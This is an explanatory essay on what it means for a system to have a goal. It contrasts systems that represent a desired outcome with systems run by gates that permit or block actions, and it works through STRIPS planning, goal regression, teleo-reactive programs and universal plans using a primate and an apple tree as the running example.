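# What it means for a system to have a goal: representing a desired outcome versus only permitting or blocking actions

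## Two ways a goal can control what a system does

A goal is a result that a system's behaviour serves to bring about. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists ascribe goals to people, animals, robots and sometimes thermostats, but these goals can control behaviour in at least two ways. Some systems represent the result they are to produce and choose actions by working out what each one would lead to. In others, a condition such as hunger switches certain behaviours on and off, and nothing inside the system represents what those behaviours are for. An observer might not notice the difference until the system meets a problem that its usual behaviours don't fit.

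The philosopher Papineau illustrates the difference in *Human Minds* with a primate that tends to shake apple trees when it is hungry, which brings down fruit, and to throw any apples within reach at predators. Suppose a predator appears when there is a laden tree nearby but no apples on the ground. In a sense the primate already has all the information it needs, namely that shaking trees produces apples and that thrown apples drive predators away. But only hunger triggers shaking. The predator triggers throwing, and with nothing to throw, the primate does nothing useful. A primate that represented the outcome it was after (predator gone) and could consult what it knew about its own actions would shake the tree.

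Papineau calls the missing step "chaining", which means joining separate pieces of information about actions so that one action supplies what the next one needs. He is concerned with inference rather than kinds of goal. Using his example to distinguish kinds of goal needs some care, because the resourceful animal differs from the stranded one in two ways. It represents an outcome, and it also stores what it knows about shaking in a form it can use for any purpose. A primate that represented "predator gone" but could use its information about shaking only in response to hunger would be just as stuck.

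### Gates

The stranded primate has a repertoire of behaviours. Papineau describes each one as a disposition to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances when a particular drive is active. A drive is an internal state, such as hunger or thirst, that makes a set of behaviours available or likely. For example, hunger makes tree-shaking available, and fear makes throwing available.

A gate, as the term is used here, is a condition that permits or blocks an action without representing what the action is for. In a system that runs on gates, an action is available only if its ordinary preconditions hold in the current state and its gate is open. For tree-shaking, the precondition is a tree within reach, and the gate might be "not already fed".

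The precondition and the gate are both conditions on acting, but the gate blocks an action that would have worked. A primate can't shake a tree unless one is in reach, which is the precondition. If a tree is in reach but the primate has a full stomach, it could still shake the tree and apples would fall, but the gate prevents it from doing so.

An open gate also doesn't produce behaviour by itself. If hunger makes shaking, digging and begging all available, something else has to determine which one happens, such as a fixed order, a difference in strength, or habit. Spurrett argues more generally, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, that representing the world does an organism no good unless something also sets priorities among the activities open to it. Gates do part of this prioritizing by ruling out some activities.

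Different literatures have different names for such conditions, among them drives, switches, filters, side constraints and procedural goals. The names blur two cases.

Some gates open and close with a need. Hunger opens the gate to feeding behaviours, and feeding removes the hunger, which shuts the gate. Because the behaviour tends to cause the change that ends it, the animal looks as if it were aiming at a full stomach and stopping once it got there.

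A standing prohibition works differently. For example, a primate may refuse to go down to the ground after dark, however hungry it is. Nothing the animal does can satisfy the prohibition and end it, and the prohibition never prompts the animal to act. It only rules out some of what the animal would otherwise do, so a system with nothing but prohibitions would have no source of behaviour. This is why calling a prohibition a "goal" sounds more strained than calling hunger one, even though neither represents an outcome if it is treated only as something that permits or blocks actions.

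### Outcome goals

An outcome goal is a representation of a desired state that the system compares with the effects its actions would have. In *Where do goals come from?*, a paper on how robots might acquire their own goals, Rolf and Asada (2014) define a goal as a set of world states that an agent desires to achieve through its own action. It is a set because most features of the world don't matter to any given goal. If the primate wants the predator gone, it doesn't matter whether the predator leaves to the left or the right. Under this definition, a wish for sunny weather isn't a goal, because the agent can't make the weather sunny. Neither is "improvement", because it doesn't specify a particular state that would count as success.

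To use such a goal, the system needs an action model, which is stored information about what each action requires and what it changes. Here *f(s, a)* is the state that the model predicts if the system does *a* in state *s*, and *G* is the set of desired states. A system with an outcome goal does *a* because *f(s, a)* is in *G*, or because further actions lead from *f(s, a)* to a state in *G*. In the second case, the system is chaining actions. Choosing actions for either reason is means-end reasoning.

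Rolf and Asada give a compact formula for the one-step case, which they take from robot control. If *t* is the target, the score of an action is

−‖*t* − *f(a)*‖² + *e(a)*

For a robot arm, *a* is a setting of the joints, *f(a)* is where the hand ends up, and *t* is where it should be. The first term is zero when the hand lands on the target and becomes more negative the farther the hand is from it. The second, *e(a)*, ranks actions by the effort they take, which matters because many joint settings put the hand in the same place. Apart from that effort, an action affects the score only through its result. If the robot is given a longer arm and *f* is corrected to match, the same target will lead to different joint settings with no further training. A gate has no counterpart to *t*, so it has nothing to compare a corrected prediction with.

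The word "because" in the definition is doing real work. Plenty of systems do things that happen to have good results. What the definition asks for is that the predicted result played a part in the choice. (A thermostat compares the actual temperature with its set-point but predicts nothing, so it fits neither definition neatly.)

An internal state such as hunger can act directly on behaviours, as a gate, or it can select a represented outcome as the target. Rolf and Asada add to their formula a function that selects the current target from the context, which can include an internal state. So hunger might permit the tree-shaking behaviour directly, or it might make "food in hand" the target and leave the action model to find a way to reach it.

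Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, distinguishes two forms of learning by reward. In stimulus-response learning, an animal that has received food for pressing a lever when a bell rings comes to press whenever it hears the bell. In response-outcome learning, the animal also learns what pressing produces. Papineau's practical test for this second form is whether the animal presses only when hungry. But an animal with a stimulus-response habit that operates only during hunger would also pass. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change the food while keeping hunger constant.

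A system can also represent an outcome without words. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, argue that the motor system represents outcomes such as grasping, as well as joint movements. A person can grasp something with the hand, with the mouth, with ordinary pliers, or with reverse pliers that grip when the hand opens. Researchers have varied the movements and the outcome independently, and some markers of motor processing follow the outcome. These representations guide action, but on Butterfill and Sinigaglia's account they can't serve as premises in practical reasoning, so having an outcome goal might not require that kind of reasoning.

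An explicit instruction doesn't necessarily represent an outcome either. *The benefits of rule following* contrasts desire-based organisms, which consult explicit representations of what they ought to do, with drive-based ones, which react through behavioural reflexes. This distinction is close to the one between outcome goals and gates but differs slightly, because an organism could consult the explicit instruction "shake trees when hungry" without representing why it should shake them.

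*Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (de Wit and Dickinson, 2009) describes two directions a decision can take. It can start from possible responses and move to their outcomes, which matches the definition above. Or the thought of an outcome can call to mind the action that obtained it in the past. This second case is harder to classify, because the system does represent the outcome, but the representation works more like a cue than like a standard for comparison. It may be best to accept that some cases fall in between.

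Some goals that sound like prohibitions are outcome goals. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) use the example of someone who wants to run the Boston marathon without getting injured. Her goal of avoiding injury leads her to start stretching once she learns that regular stretching prevents injuries. A gate such as "never run on ice" would have kept her off the ice but given her no push towards stretching. Abel and Ho think the way goals readily combine with new knowledge about the world is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

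### The outcome and the state inside the agent

The word "goal" is also ambiguous between an outcome and something in the agent's head. Butterfill (2021), in *Goals and Targets*, imagines swinging a small child around, which makes her laugh and also breaks a vase. The goal was only to make her laugh. Butterfill uses "goal" to mean the laughing itself, an actual or possible outcome of the action, rather than anything in the head of the person swinging her.

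That leaves open what makes one outcome the goal and the other an accident. For Butterfill and Sinigaglia, it is an inner state, either an intention or a motor representation, that represents the outcome and causes the action in a way that would normally help the outcome occur. An outcome goal is a state of this kind. But an action might also count as directed to an outcome for some other reason. The hungry primate's shaking leads to food, and according to Papineau, the animal is disposed to shake because its ancestors got food that way. We can say that the shaking has food as its goal without settling whether anything in the primate represents food.

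Observers readily confuse the two questions, and Butterfill's description of goal-tracking helps explain why. Planning goes from a goal to the best available means of achieving it. An observer can run the same inference backwards: this animal has adopted these means, these means are a best available way of getting that outcome, so that outcome is its goal. The observer needs no information about the animal's mind to do this, and would conclude that the goal is food for both the gated primate and the planning one.

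### Where the two come apart

The two kinds of system look alike because natural selection or training shapes a gated repertoire until the behaviours the gate lets through mostly produce what the animal needs. As long as hungry animals can still get apples by shaking trees, "shake when hungry" and "do whatever gets food" lead to the same behaviour.

Suppose each primate is still hungry but has lost its taste for this valley's apples because they made it ill. Hunger still permits shaking, so the gated primate goes on shaking trees until new experience weakens the habit. The other primate no longer wants the apples, so it can stop before shaking another tree. In a test called outcome devaluation, experimenters make a reward unattractive after training, then check whether the trained action becomes less frequent while no further reward is given.

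The effects of an action can also change. Abel and Ho mention a rat that has learned its way to water in a maze before the experimenter moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after minimal training, researchers take that as evidence that it represents a goal. A rat with a habitual response to thirst would keep going there for a while.

In other cases, the situation is new but the actions work as they always did, as with the predator and the apple tree. This case isn't a decisive test. Papineau points out that if some ancestors had happened to shake trees when predators appeared, selection could have made this a third disposition, and the primate would then shake the tree without reasoning. He also describes a subtler route, in which hunger might give the animal an acquired desire to have apples to hand, and experience would then dispose it to shake trees whenever that desire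 was active. If predators came to trigger the same desire, the animal would shake the tree then too. Papineau is willing to call this an inference, which the animal performs by combining two dispositions.

A single success is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism, and it helps to vary the problem. An experimenter could strip the tree and leave some apples under a log that the primate knows how to roll over. An animal with only the extra disposition would keep shaking the bare tree, while one that wants the predator gone and has a working action model would roll the log. Failure is ambiguous too, because an animal with an outcome goal will also do nothing if its model lacks the relevant entry or if it can't put two entries together.

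None of this settles which systems should be called "goal-directed". Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, reports a standard division between response behaviour, which is explained by associations, and purposive action, which must be explained by the agent's purposes. Gated behaviour seems to belong in the first group. Papineau would disagree, because he thinks that even a fish's hunger represents the outcome it exists to secure, although he accepts that a fish can't chain if its information is held only in innate dispositions. The forum sequence *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour* has a more practical purpose. It aims to predict what goal-directed systems would do in counterfactual cases and in conditions unlike those they came from, and such predictions depend much more on a system's mechanism than on whether it is called goal-directed.

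## Planning by comparing the desired outcome with the effects of actions

An outcome goal doesn't by itself determine which action to take. The threatened primate wants the predator gone, but that goal doesn't include climbing a tree. Choosing an action that will achieve the goal requires a procedure, and computer scientists have specified several in enough detail to run on a computer.

Means-ends analysis is one of the oldest methods of this kind. It was used in the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built in the late 1950s. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) gives an early account of it. GPS compares the present state with the desired one, finds a difference, and looks up an action, called an operator, that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator's conditions hold, GPS applies it and compares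 the states again. If they don't, meeting them becomes a subgoal, which GPS handles in the same way as the original goal.

A well-known example is a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, and driving reduces distance. But the car won't start without a new battery, so getting one becomes a subgoal. A repair shop could fit the battery, but the shop first has to know that he needs it, so he telephones the shop. Each subgoal leads to the next until he reaches an action with no obvious connection to nursery school.

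### Writing an action down

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) combined means-ends analysis with a more explicit description of actions. STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, was the planner for Shakey, one of the first robots to use AI. Each action has a precondition, an add list of facts that the action makes true, and a delete list of facts that might no longer be true afterwards. For example, to push a box from *m* to *n*, the robot and the box must both be at *m*. Pushing deletes those two facts and adds that both are at *n*.

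Anything on neither list stays as it was. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a textbook chapter, calls this the STRIPS assumption, and its example of a delivery robot shows how much writing the assumption saves. The robot carries coffee and mail between four places. Five features describe its situation, which gives 64 possible states, and a complete table of results would need a line for every action possible in each state. Adding a sixth feature, such as the robot's battery level, would mean rewriting the whole table. In STRIPS form, picking up coffee takes one line: the robot must be at the coffee shop without coffee, and afterwards it has coffee. But an action's effects can't depend directly on the circumstances, so "move clockwise" has to become four actions, one for each starting place.

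The primate's action model might look like this in the same form:

| Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| shake | at tree, tree laden | apples on ground | tree laden |
| pick up | apples on ground | apple in hand | nothing |
| throw | apple in hand | predator gone | apple in hand |
| eat | apple in hand | fed | apple in hand |

(Picking up deletes nothing because one shake brings down plenty of apples.)

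### From "predator gone" back to the tree

A planner can work backwards through a table like this by a procedure called goal regression. Let *G* be the set of facts to achieve, and let pre(*a*), add(*a*) and del(*a*) be the three entries for action *a*. If *a* is to be the last action, the facts that must hold just before it are

*R*(*G*, *a*) = (*G* − add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*)

The planner removes from the goal *G* whatever the action *a* adds, then puts in whatever *a* needs. Wickler's *Class Goal*, the documentation for a piece of planning software, gives the steps in the same order. To be eligible, an action has to add at least one member of *G*, or it contributes nothing. It also can't delete any member of *G*, because then *G* would be false as soon as the action was over.

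The formula works because doing *a* in state *s* produces the state (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). If *a* deletes nothing in *G*, then *G* holds afterwards as long as every member of *G* that *a* doesn't add was already true in *s*. So *R*(*G*, *a*) describes exactly the states in which the primate could do *a* and end up with *G*.

Suppose the primate is at a laden tree with a predator close by and no apples on the ground. Planning starts from *G* = {predator gone}, which isn't true yet and which only throwing adds. Regressing through "throw" replaces "predator gone" with what throwing needs, {apple in hand}. Only picking up adds that, and it needs {apples on ground}. Shaking adds that, and it needs {at tree, tree laden}. Both are already true, so the derivation stops. Reading the actions in reverse gives the plan: shake, pick up, throw.

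The test for deletions hasn't mattered so far, but it would if the primate wanted the predator gone and an apple still in its hand at the end. Throwing couldn't be the last action, because it deletes "apple in hand". Picking up an apple could be the last action, and regressing through it gives {predator gone, apples on ground}. From there the derivation would go back through throwing, picking up and shaking, so the plan would be the old one with a second apple picked up at the end.

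STRIPS uses a theorem prover to try to prove the goal from its description of the current state, rather than regressing the whole goal in this way. If the proof fails, the unfinished part serves as the "difference". STRIPS compares this with the add lists to find actions whose effects would let the proof continue, then makes the precondition of one of them a subgoal. When a precondition already holds, STRIPS applies the action to its description of the world and tries again from the new state. It therefore uses the add lists both when working backwards to find subgoals and when working forwards to predict what follows from each action.

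### Which step needs the effects

With only the "needs" column, the primate would know that it can shake the tree right now. A gated system has that information and its gate, but it has no entry connecting shaking with apples on the ground.

In the derivation, the primate uses that connection to select actions. It selects "throw" because "predator gone" is on that action's add list, and "shake" because "apples on ground" is on its add list. Without the add lists, the primate could still list the conditions for each action, but it couldn't tell which actions were relevant to getting rid of the predator. The delete lists rule out actions that would undo part of the goal.

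Searching forwards from the current state also requires knowing the effects of actions. The primate would have to predict the state of the world after shaking to discover that picking up had become possible. GPS uses information about effects too. It looks up operators by the kind of difference they reduce, so an entry that pairs distance with driving records what driving changes, indexed by the effect instead of the action. However, a designer can run the derivation in advance and store only the resulting steps, so that the system following them needs no record of effects.

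A plan can also explicitly represent the purpose of each step. Pollock does this in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents* with "causal links", a device from earlier planning research. In the primate's plan, one link would record that shaking is meant to put apples on the ground so that the primate can pick one up. If no apples fall, the link shows what has gone wrong and which later step is affected.

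### One action model, many goals

If the primate is hungry and there is no predator, the goal becomes {fed}. Eating adds that fact and requires an apple in hand. The rest of the derivation is the same as before, so the plan is to shake, pick up and eat. Only the starting facts have changed. If the primate just wants apples on the ground for its young, one shake is enough. The primate needs no new rule connecting shaking with predators or with its young.

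New information likewise applies to every relevant goal. Suppose the primate learns that rolling a certain log exposes apples underneath. This adds one row to the table, with "apples on ground" in its add column. The primate can now use the log for feeding, defence or any other goal that requires apples, including goals it has never had before. If the tree dies, changing one fact about the tree removes shaking it from all of those plans.

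Fikes and Nilsson demonstrated this in a simulated world with a corridor, four rooms, three boxes and a light switch too high for the robot to reach. They gave STRIPS seven kinds of action, including pushing things, going through doors and climbing on and off boxes. They then set three tasks, keeping the actions and starting state the same and changing only the goal formula: turn on the light, push the three boxes together, and go to a spot in another room. STRIPS solved all three, with plans of six, four and five actions. Its searches were fairly small. The largest search tree, for the light switch, had 21 nodes, 13 of them on the path to the solution.

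Three tasks in one small world don't show how widely the method works. But Fikes and Nilsson also gave a reason for building such a system. They argued that any stock of ready-made procedures is finite, so tasks just outside it would require the robot to chain existing actions into something new. This was a reply to researchers who thought it would be easier to program every procedure a robot might need by hand. Fikes and Nilsson agreed that a large stock was desirable, and they didn't claim that chaining would take the robot very far beyond it, because the number of combinations to search grows too quickly.

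### Goals that get in each other's way

When a goal has several parts, planning for them one at a time can fail, even in very simple cases. The classic example is the Sussman anomaly, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Blocks A and B are on the table, and block C is on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Only one block can move at a time, and neither it nor the block it is placed on can have anything on top.

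Suppose the planner starts with "A on B". It moves C to the table to uncover A, then puts A on B. It must then put B on C, but A is on top of B, so it has to take A off again, undoing the part of the goal it just achieved. Starting with "B on C" leads to the same problem. The planner can put B on C immediately, but that leaves A at the bottom of a stack of three, and uncovering A means taking B off C.

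The answer is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The first and last moves are for "A on B", and the middle one is for "B on C". It is impossible to finish one part of the goal before starting on the other in only three moves.

Regressing both parts of the goal together finds the answer. If the last move is A onto B, then just before it B must be on C, A must be on the table, and neither A nor B can have anything on top of it. Regressing through "B onto C" and then "C to the table" leads to facts that are all true at the start. B onto C can't be the last move, because just before it A would have to be on B while B had nothing on top of it. So the anomaly is a problem for planners that complete the parts of a goal in sequence, and isn't caused by representing the outcome.

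Something similar seems to have happened when STRIPS planned how to turn on the light. In its plan, the robot goes to a box, climbs on it, climbs off, pushes the box to the switch, climbs on again and turns on the light. The first climb is unnecessary. To turn on the light, the robot must be on a box and the box must be next to the switch, and STRIPS apparently planned for the first requirement before the second. Fikes and Nilsson attributed the detour to the search heuristics, which tended to follow one line of the search in depth.

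Tate (1975) calls cases like these "interaction problems" in his thesis. Another of his examples is swapping the contents of two computer registers. Copying the second register into the first achieves half of the swap but overwrites the value that the other half needs. Reversing the order destroys the other value. A planner moving blocks can recover from a bad start by making extra moves, but an overwritten value is lost unless the program has first saved it in a third place.

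Sometimes no ordering of actions will achieve all of an agent's goals. *A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) points out that a planning goal only divides states into those that satisfy it and those that don't, so the planner has no way to choose between two plans that both succeed or two that both fall short. The paper shows that if a system has several independent goals and counts every state satisfying a goal as at least as good as every state violating it, it can distinguish only total success, partial success and total failure. For example, a primate that could save either its life or its food, but not both, would have no reason to prefer one over the other, because both outcomes are partial successes.

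Doyle and colleagues treat a goal as a preference for one condition over its opposite, with everything else equal. They show that when goals express desires, the usual planning operation of splitting a joint goal into separate ones is not always valid. For example, someone may want to leave her old job and start a new one, but would rather do neither than do just one of them. A planner that carried out half of the plan after the other half had failed could leave her worse off than if it had done nothing.

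### The size of the search

A world described by *n* yes-or-no facts has up to 2ⁿ states, so twenty facts allow more than a million. Plans can also be very long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of discs has to move from one peg to another without a larger disc sitting on a smaller one. With twenty discs, this takes 1,048,575 moves.

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a propositional STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete, even if each action has no more than two preconditions and two effects. "Propositional" means that each fact is either true or false, as in the primate's table. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. No known method solves all of them without taking exponential time in the worst case.

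Much of the difficulty comes from the delete lists. If no action made a fact false, and goals and preconditions only required facts to be true, the planner could apply every possible action, add the results, and repeat until nothing new appeared. This would take at most *n* rounds, because each round before the last must add at least one fact. The planner would then only need to check whether the goal is among the facts. When actions can undo each other's results, their order matters, and the planner may have to consider a huge number of orders.

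These are worst-case results, so planning can still be feasible in practice. The primate, for example, had only one relevant action to consider at each step. But giving a system an outcome goal and an action model doesn't guarantee that it can find a plan in the time available. An animal facing a predator doesn't have time for an exhaustive search, and it could do better by throwing whatever is at hand than by continuing to plan.

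### When the action model is wrong or incomplete

A planner finds plans that work according to its action model. Fikes and Nilsson mention that the robot at their institute couldn't climb boxes or turn on light switches. STRIPS produced the plan anyway, because the model included those actions. If the primate falsely believed that shouting drives predators away, it would form a one-step plan that gets it killed, while a gated animal with no beliefs about predators would keep throwing apples. Real consequences shaped the gated response, but they help a planner only if its model reflects them.

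The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (2010) lists the conditions that classical planning assumes: the agent can observe everything relevant, its actions have definite results, nothing else changes the world, and there are no other agents. The apple-tree problem violates at least the last two, because the predator might move while the primate is shaking the tree. The plan doesn't account for this.

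Pollock argues that an agent with incomplete knowledge can't plan in the conventional way, even if it has no false beliefs. He accepts the basic idea of goal regression but criticizes how conventional planners combine plans for the parts of a goal. They make a plan for each part, check that the plans don't interfere, repair any interference they find, and only then propose the combined plan. A repair might change the order of the steps or prevent a step from having its harmful effect. For example, if opening the front door lets the cat out only when the cat is in the hall, the plan can include shutting the cat in the kitchen first.

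To be sure that two plans don't interfere, the planner has to know everything that their steps would bring about. Applied planning systems manage this because someone has put all the relevant effects into a table in advance. According to Pollock, an agent acting independently in a complicated world can't rely on such a table. It has to work out many consequences for itself, and sometimes it has to go and look. (To plan its afternoon, it may need to find out what time it is, which means planning a trip to the next room where the clock is.)

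This makes the check for interference open-ended. Enough reasoning might reveal interference if it exists, but if there is none, the agent may never be able to rule it out, and would keep checking without ever proposing the plan. Pollock supports this with a theorem that if a procedure can list the true statements about what actions do, but no procedure can decide in every case whether such a statement is true, then no procedure can list all and only the correct pairs of problems and solutions. A different planning algorithm therefore wouldn't help.

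Pollock fixes this by making the planner's conclusion defeasible, that is, reasonable to accept but open to withdrawal. Given a plan for each part of the goal, the agent provisionally concludes that the combined plan will work. It then looks for interference. If it finds some, it withdraws the conclusion and tries to fix the plan. If it has found none by the time it has to act, it goes ahead. Pollock built a planner of this kind in OSCAR, his system for defeasible reasoning. He thinks people plan in the same way, though he bases this more on common sense and introspection than on experiments.

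The effects in the primate's four-row table are finite and explicit, so a program can check every combination, however slowly, and the criticism doesn't apply. It does apply to any agent that keeps discovering new consequences of its actions, and regressing the whole goal at once wouldn't solve the problem. The rule rejects an action if its delete list includes part of the goal, but if that list may be incomplete, an action that passes the test could still delete part of the goal.

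Pollock also argues that the conventional account runs into the frame problem, that of justifying the assumption that facts persist when nothing is known to have changed them. STRIPS simply builds in this assumption. Pollock thinks an agent can reasonably expect only some kinds of facts to persist, so he restricts the goals and subgoals that regression can handle.

Both of his changes weaken what a planner can guarantee, but the agent still represents the desired outcome and compares it with what its actions would do. It chooses an action because it expects the action to help bring about the goal, though it no longer has to prove that the action will.

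## What stored rules can solve without representing an outcome

A planner works out which actions lead to a goal when a problem arises. A designer could do that work beforehand and store only the action to take in each state. If the stored rules cover every state, the system can reach the goal from anywhere the planner could, without representing the goal.

### Compiling a goal into gates

Suppose the world has a finite number of states, every action has one known result, and the system can always tell which state it is in. Let *d(s)* be the smallest number of actions that lead from state *s* to the set of desired states, *G*. A computer can find *d* by starting from *G* and working outwards. States in *G* get 0, states one action away get 1, and so on until no new states turn up. The designer then opens the gate on action *a* in state *s* only if *a* is possible there and

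*d(f(s, a))* = *d(s)* − 1

where *f(s, a)* is again the state that *a* leads to. So the only open actions are those on a shortest path to the goal. If several are open, it doesn't matter which one the system takes. Every action brings it one step closer, so it reaches *G* in *d(s)* steps, and all the gates are then closed. They also stay closed in states from which no sequence of actions leads to *G*.

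The designer needs *G*, *f* and *d* to work out the gates, but the finished system only needs to store which actions are open in each state.

The four actions in the primate's table involve six facts, so there are 64 states. Compiling the goal {predator gone} gives these gates, on top of each action's ordinary preconditions:

| Action | Gate is open when |
|---|---|
| throw | predator present |
| pick up | predator present, no apple in hand |
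| shake | predator present, no apple in hand, no apples on ground |
| eat | never |

If a predator appears when the primate is at a laden tree with no apples on the ground, the gates allow only shaking, then only picking up, then only throwing. The stranded primate failed in this situation because only hunger opened its gate on shaking, and with different gates it would have survived. The predator is present in 32 of the 64 states, and with these gates the primate gets rid of it from 26 of them. In the other six, the primate can't get an apple, so a planner with the same four actions would fail too.

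The same rules fail if the goal changes to {fed}. When there is no predator, a hungry primate under a tree full of apples goes without food because every gate is closed. When there is a predator, the primate throws every apple it picks up. The gated primate needs a new condition on all four actions to reach the new goal, whereas a planner would need only the goal itself.

Changing what an action does causes similar trouble. Suppose the primate can also shout, but shouting achieves nothing, so its gate never opens. Then a new kind of predator arrives, which ignores apples and runs away from noise. Correcting the action model means moving "predator gone" from the add list for throwing to the one for shouting, and the planner's next plan is to shout. The gated primate shakes the tree, then goes on picking up apples and throwing them. (A planner would do the same until its model was corrected.)

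Someone could rerun the calculation and give the primate new gates. But the primate would have to store *G* and *f* to do this itself, and it would then have an outcome goal again.

Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* describes Drummond's "situated control rules", which come from projecting the effects of possible actions forward to some limit. The rules permit only actions that lead to a state from which the goal might still be reachable. This is looser than the shortest-path condition. It would let the primate pick up apples indefinitely, because extra apples never make the predator harder to drive away.

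### Putting rules in order

Nilsson's own proposal is the teleo-reactive program, an ordered list of rules that each pair a condition with an action. The robot carries out the action of the first rule whose condition is true. The top condition is the goal, and its action is to do nothing. For the primate, the list would be:

1. predator gone → do nothing
2. apple in hand → throw
3. apples on ground → pick up
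4. at tree, tree laden → shake

This is a shorter form of the table of gates. The primate reaches rule 4 only if the first three conditions are false, so rule 4 doesn't need to include them. "Predator gone" is therefore a negative precondition on every rule below it, and when it is true, all of those rules are blocked.

A list like this can solve a problem with several steps because the programmer writes it backwards from the goal. Throwing comes second because it makes the first condition true, and picking up comes third because it makes the second true. Nilsson calls this the regression property. Each condition below the top is what must hold just before the action for a higher condition to become true, and a planner uses the same calculation to find it. If the list also covers every possible situation, it always reaches its goal, barring errors in sensing or acting. The primate's list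 doesn't cover every situation, but a fifth rule, "otherwise → walk to a laden tree", would fill the gap as long as there was one to reach.

The rules don't state the effects of the actions, but those effects determine which order works. If the programmer swapped rules 2 and 3, each would still look sensible by itself, but the primate would keep picking up apples and never throw one. Picking up an apple leaves others on the ground, so "apples on ground" would stay true.

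Because the robot checks the conditions continuously, it can cope with setbacks and take advantage of luck. If the primate drops its apple, it goes back to rule 3, and if another primate hands it an apple, it goes straight to rule 2. Nilsson tested such programs on simulated robots that build structures out of bars. A robot does nothing while its structure is complete, starts work again if something disturbs the structure, and continues from whatever another robot has already built. Nilsson also reports that a real robot followed walls and corridors despite large sensor errors and people deliberately trying to confuse it.

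A teleo-reactive program can also have parameters. Nilsson's program for going to a place has three rules: if the robot is at the place, do nothing; if it is facing the place, move forward; otherwise, turn. The place is a parameter set when the program runs, so the same rules work for any destination, including one that moves. The robot compares its position with a stored target but, like a thermostat, it doesn't predict what its actions would do. The program can't take a different kind of goal, such as holding a bar.

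### Doing the reasoning before the robot runs

In these examples, a programmer works backwards from the goal by hand. Kaelbling and Rosenschein's *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* describes Gapps, a language whose compiler does part of this work. The programmer supplies a top-level goal and a set of goal-reduction rules, which replace a goal with something more specific. For instance, a robot may need to have a hammer and a saw at the same time. If it has the hammer, the goal reduces to keeping the hammer and getting the saw, and vice versa. If it has neither, it should get the closer one first.

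The compiler applies these rules until it has a list of conditions, each paired with a basic action. To combine two goals, it pairs each condition-action rule for the first goal with each one for the second and keeps the pairs whose actions are compatible. For example, a robot can move and talk at once, but it can't set the same wheel to two speeds. The compiler turns the result into a circuit. When the robot runs, the circuit tests the conditions and outputs the action for the first one that is true.

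Kaelbling's *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* gives two reasons for using a circuit of this kind instead of a planner. A planner may not finish in time, whereas the circuit responds within a fixed time. Kaelbling also thought the vast majority of what any agent does is routine and needs no general planning.

One of Kaelbling and Rosenschein's robots appears to weigh one goal against another, although a compiler did all the reasoning about its goals beforehand. The robot has three aims, in order of priority: don't crash, get a block into a certain room, and don't bother people. It normally pushes the block. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't get behind it without hitting a wall, so it drops its lowest priority and asks a person to move the block. Once the block is out of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing.

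Kaelbling and Rosenschein call a goal fixed in advance "static" and say it is "nothing more than a specification". It helps the designer organize the robot's behaviour, whether or not the robot has the goal in any further sense.

Their robots can also receive goals while running. The simplest way is to give the robot a static goal of following orders, then treat each order as something it perceives. The compiled program checks the type of each order and sends it to the right rules. An order to go somewhere can name any place, but the program has no rules for types of order that the programmer didn't anticipate. Alternatively, the robot can apply the goal-reduction rules as it runs, but then it has to store descriptions of goals.

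### How large the table gets

In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed that a planner build one "universal plan" containing every ordinary plan for a goal. What happens around the robot determines which part of the plan it carries out. In one of his examples, a robot stacks blocks while a baby wanders about moving them. An ordinary plan would fail as soon as the baby intervened, but a universal plan already includes an action for the new arrangement.

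A plain table can become very large because it needs a line for each state. Twenty yes-or-no features mean 1,048,576 lines, which isn't much for a computer, but thirty would need about a billion and fifty would need more than a quadrillion. Each table also serves only one goal. A goal can require each feature to be true, require it to be false, or leave it open, so twenty features allow 3²⁰ possible goals, or about 3.5 billion (including the empty goal, which every state satisfies). Storing a separate table for each would take about 3.7 quadrillion lines. An action model has one entry for each action whatever the goal is, but the planner then has to search.

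A circuit can calculate the action from the features, so a system doesn't have to store a table line by line. Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* that this doesn't usually help. He defined a universal plan as any function from situations to actions, then compared the number of such functions with the number of circuits of a given size. There are far fewer small circuits than functions, so most universal plans need circuits whose size grows exponentially with the number of features. For twenty features and a single action, his formula gives roughly 31,000 components, and each extra feature nearly doubles that.

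Ginsberg's test case was to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can be arranged in more than 9! (362,880) ways. Nilsson had already produced a universal plan for this problem, but he had added sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move next. Ginsberg thought it hardly surprising that a universal plan could succeed with such help.

His claim was narrower than his title, which calls universal planning an almost universally bad idea. He considered it impractical to store a response to every situation in advance. He didn't deny that a designer could prepare for all the reasonably likely situations, and he thought rough universal plans were fine for tasks such as playing a video game. But he expected a system without run-time planning to remain limited by what its designers had thought of.

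Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that Ginsberg's count applies to arbitrary functions. Ginsberg's argument would also show that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have regularities that a designer can exploit. A system can also remember information between steps, which a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense can't.

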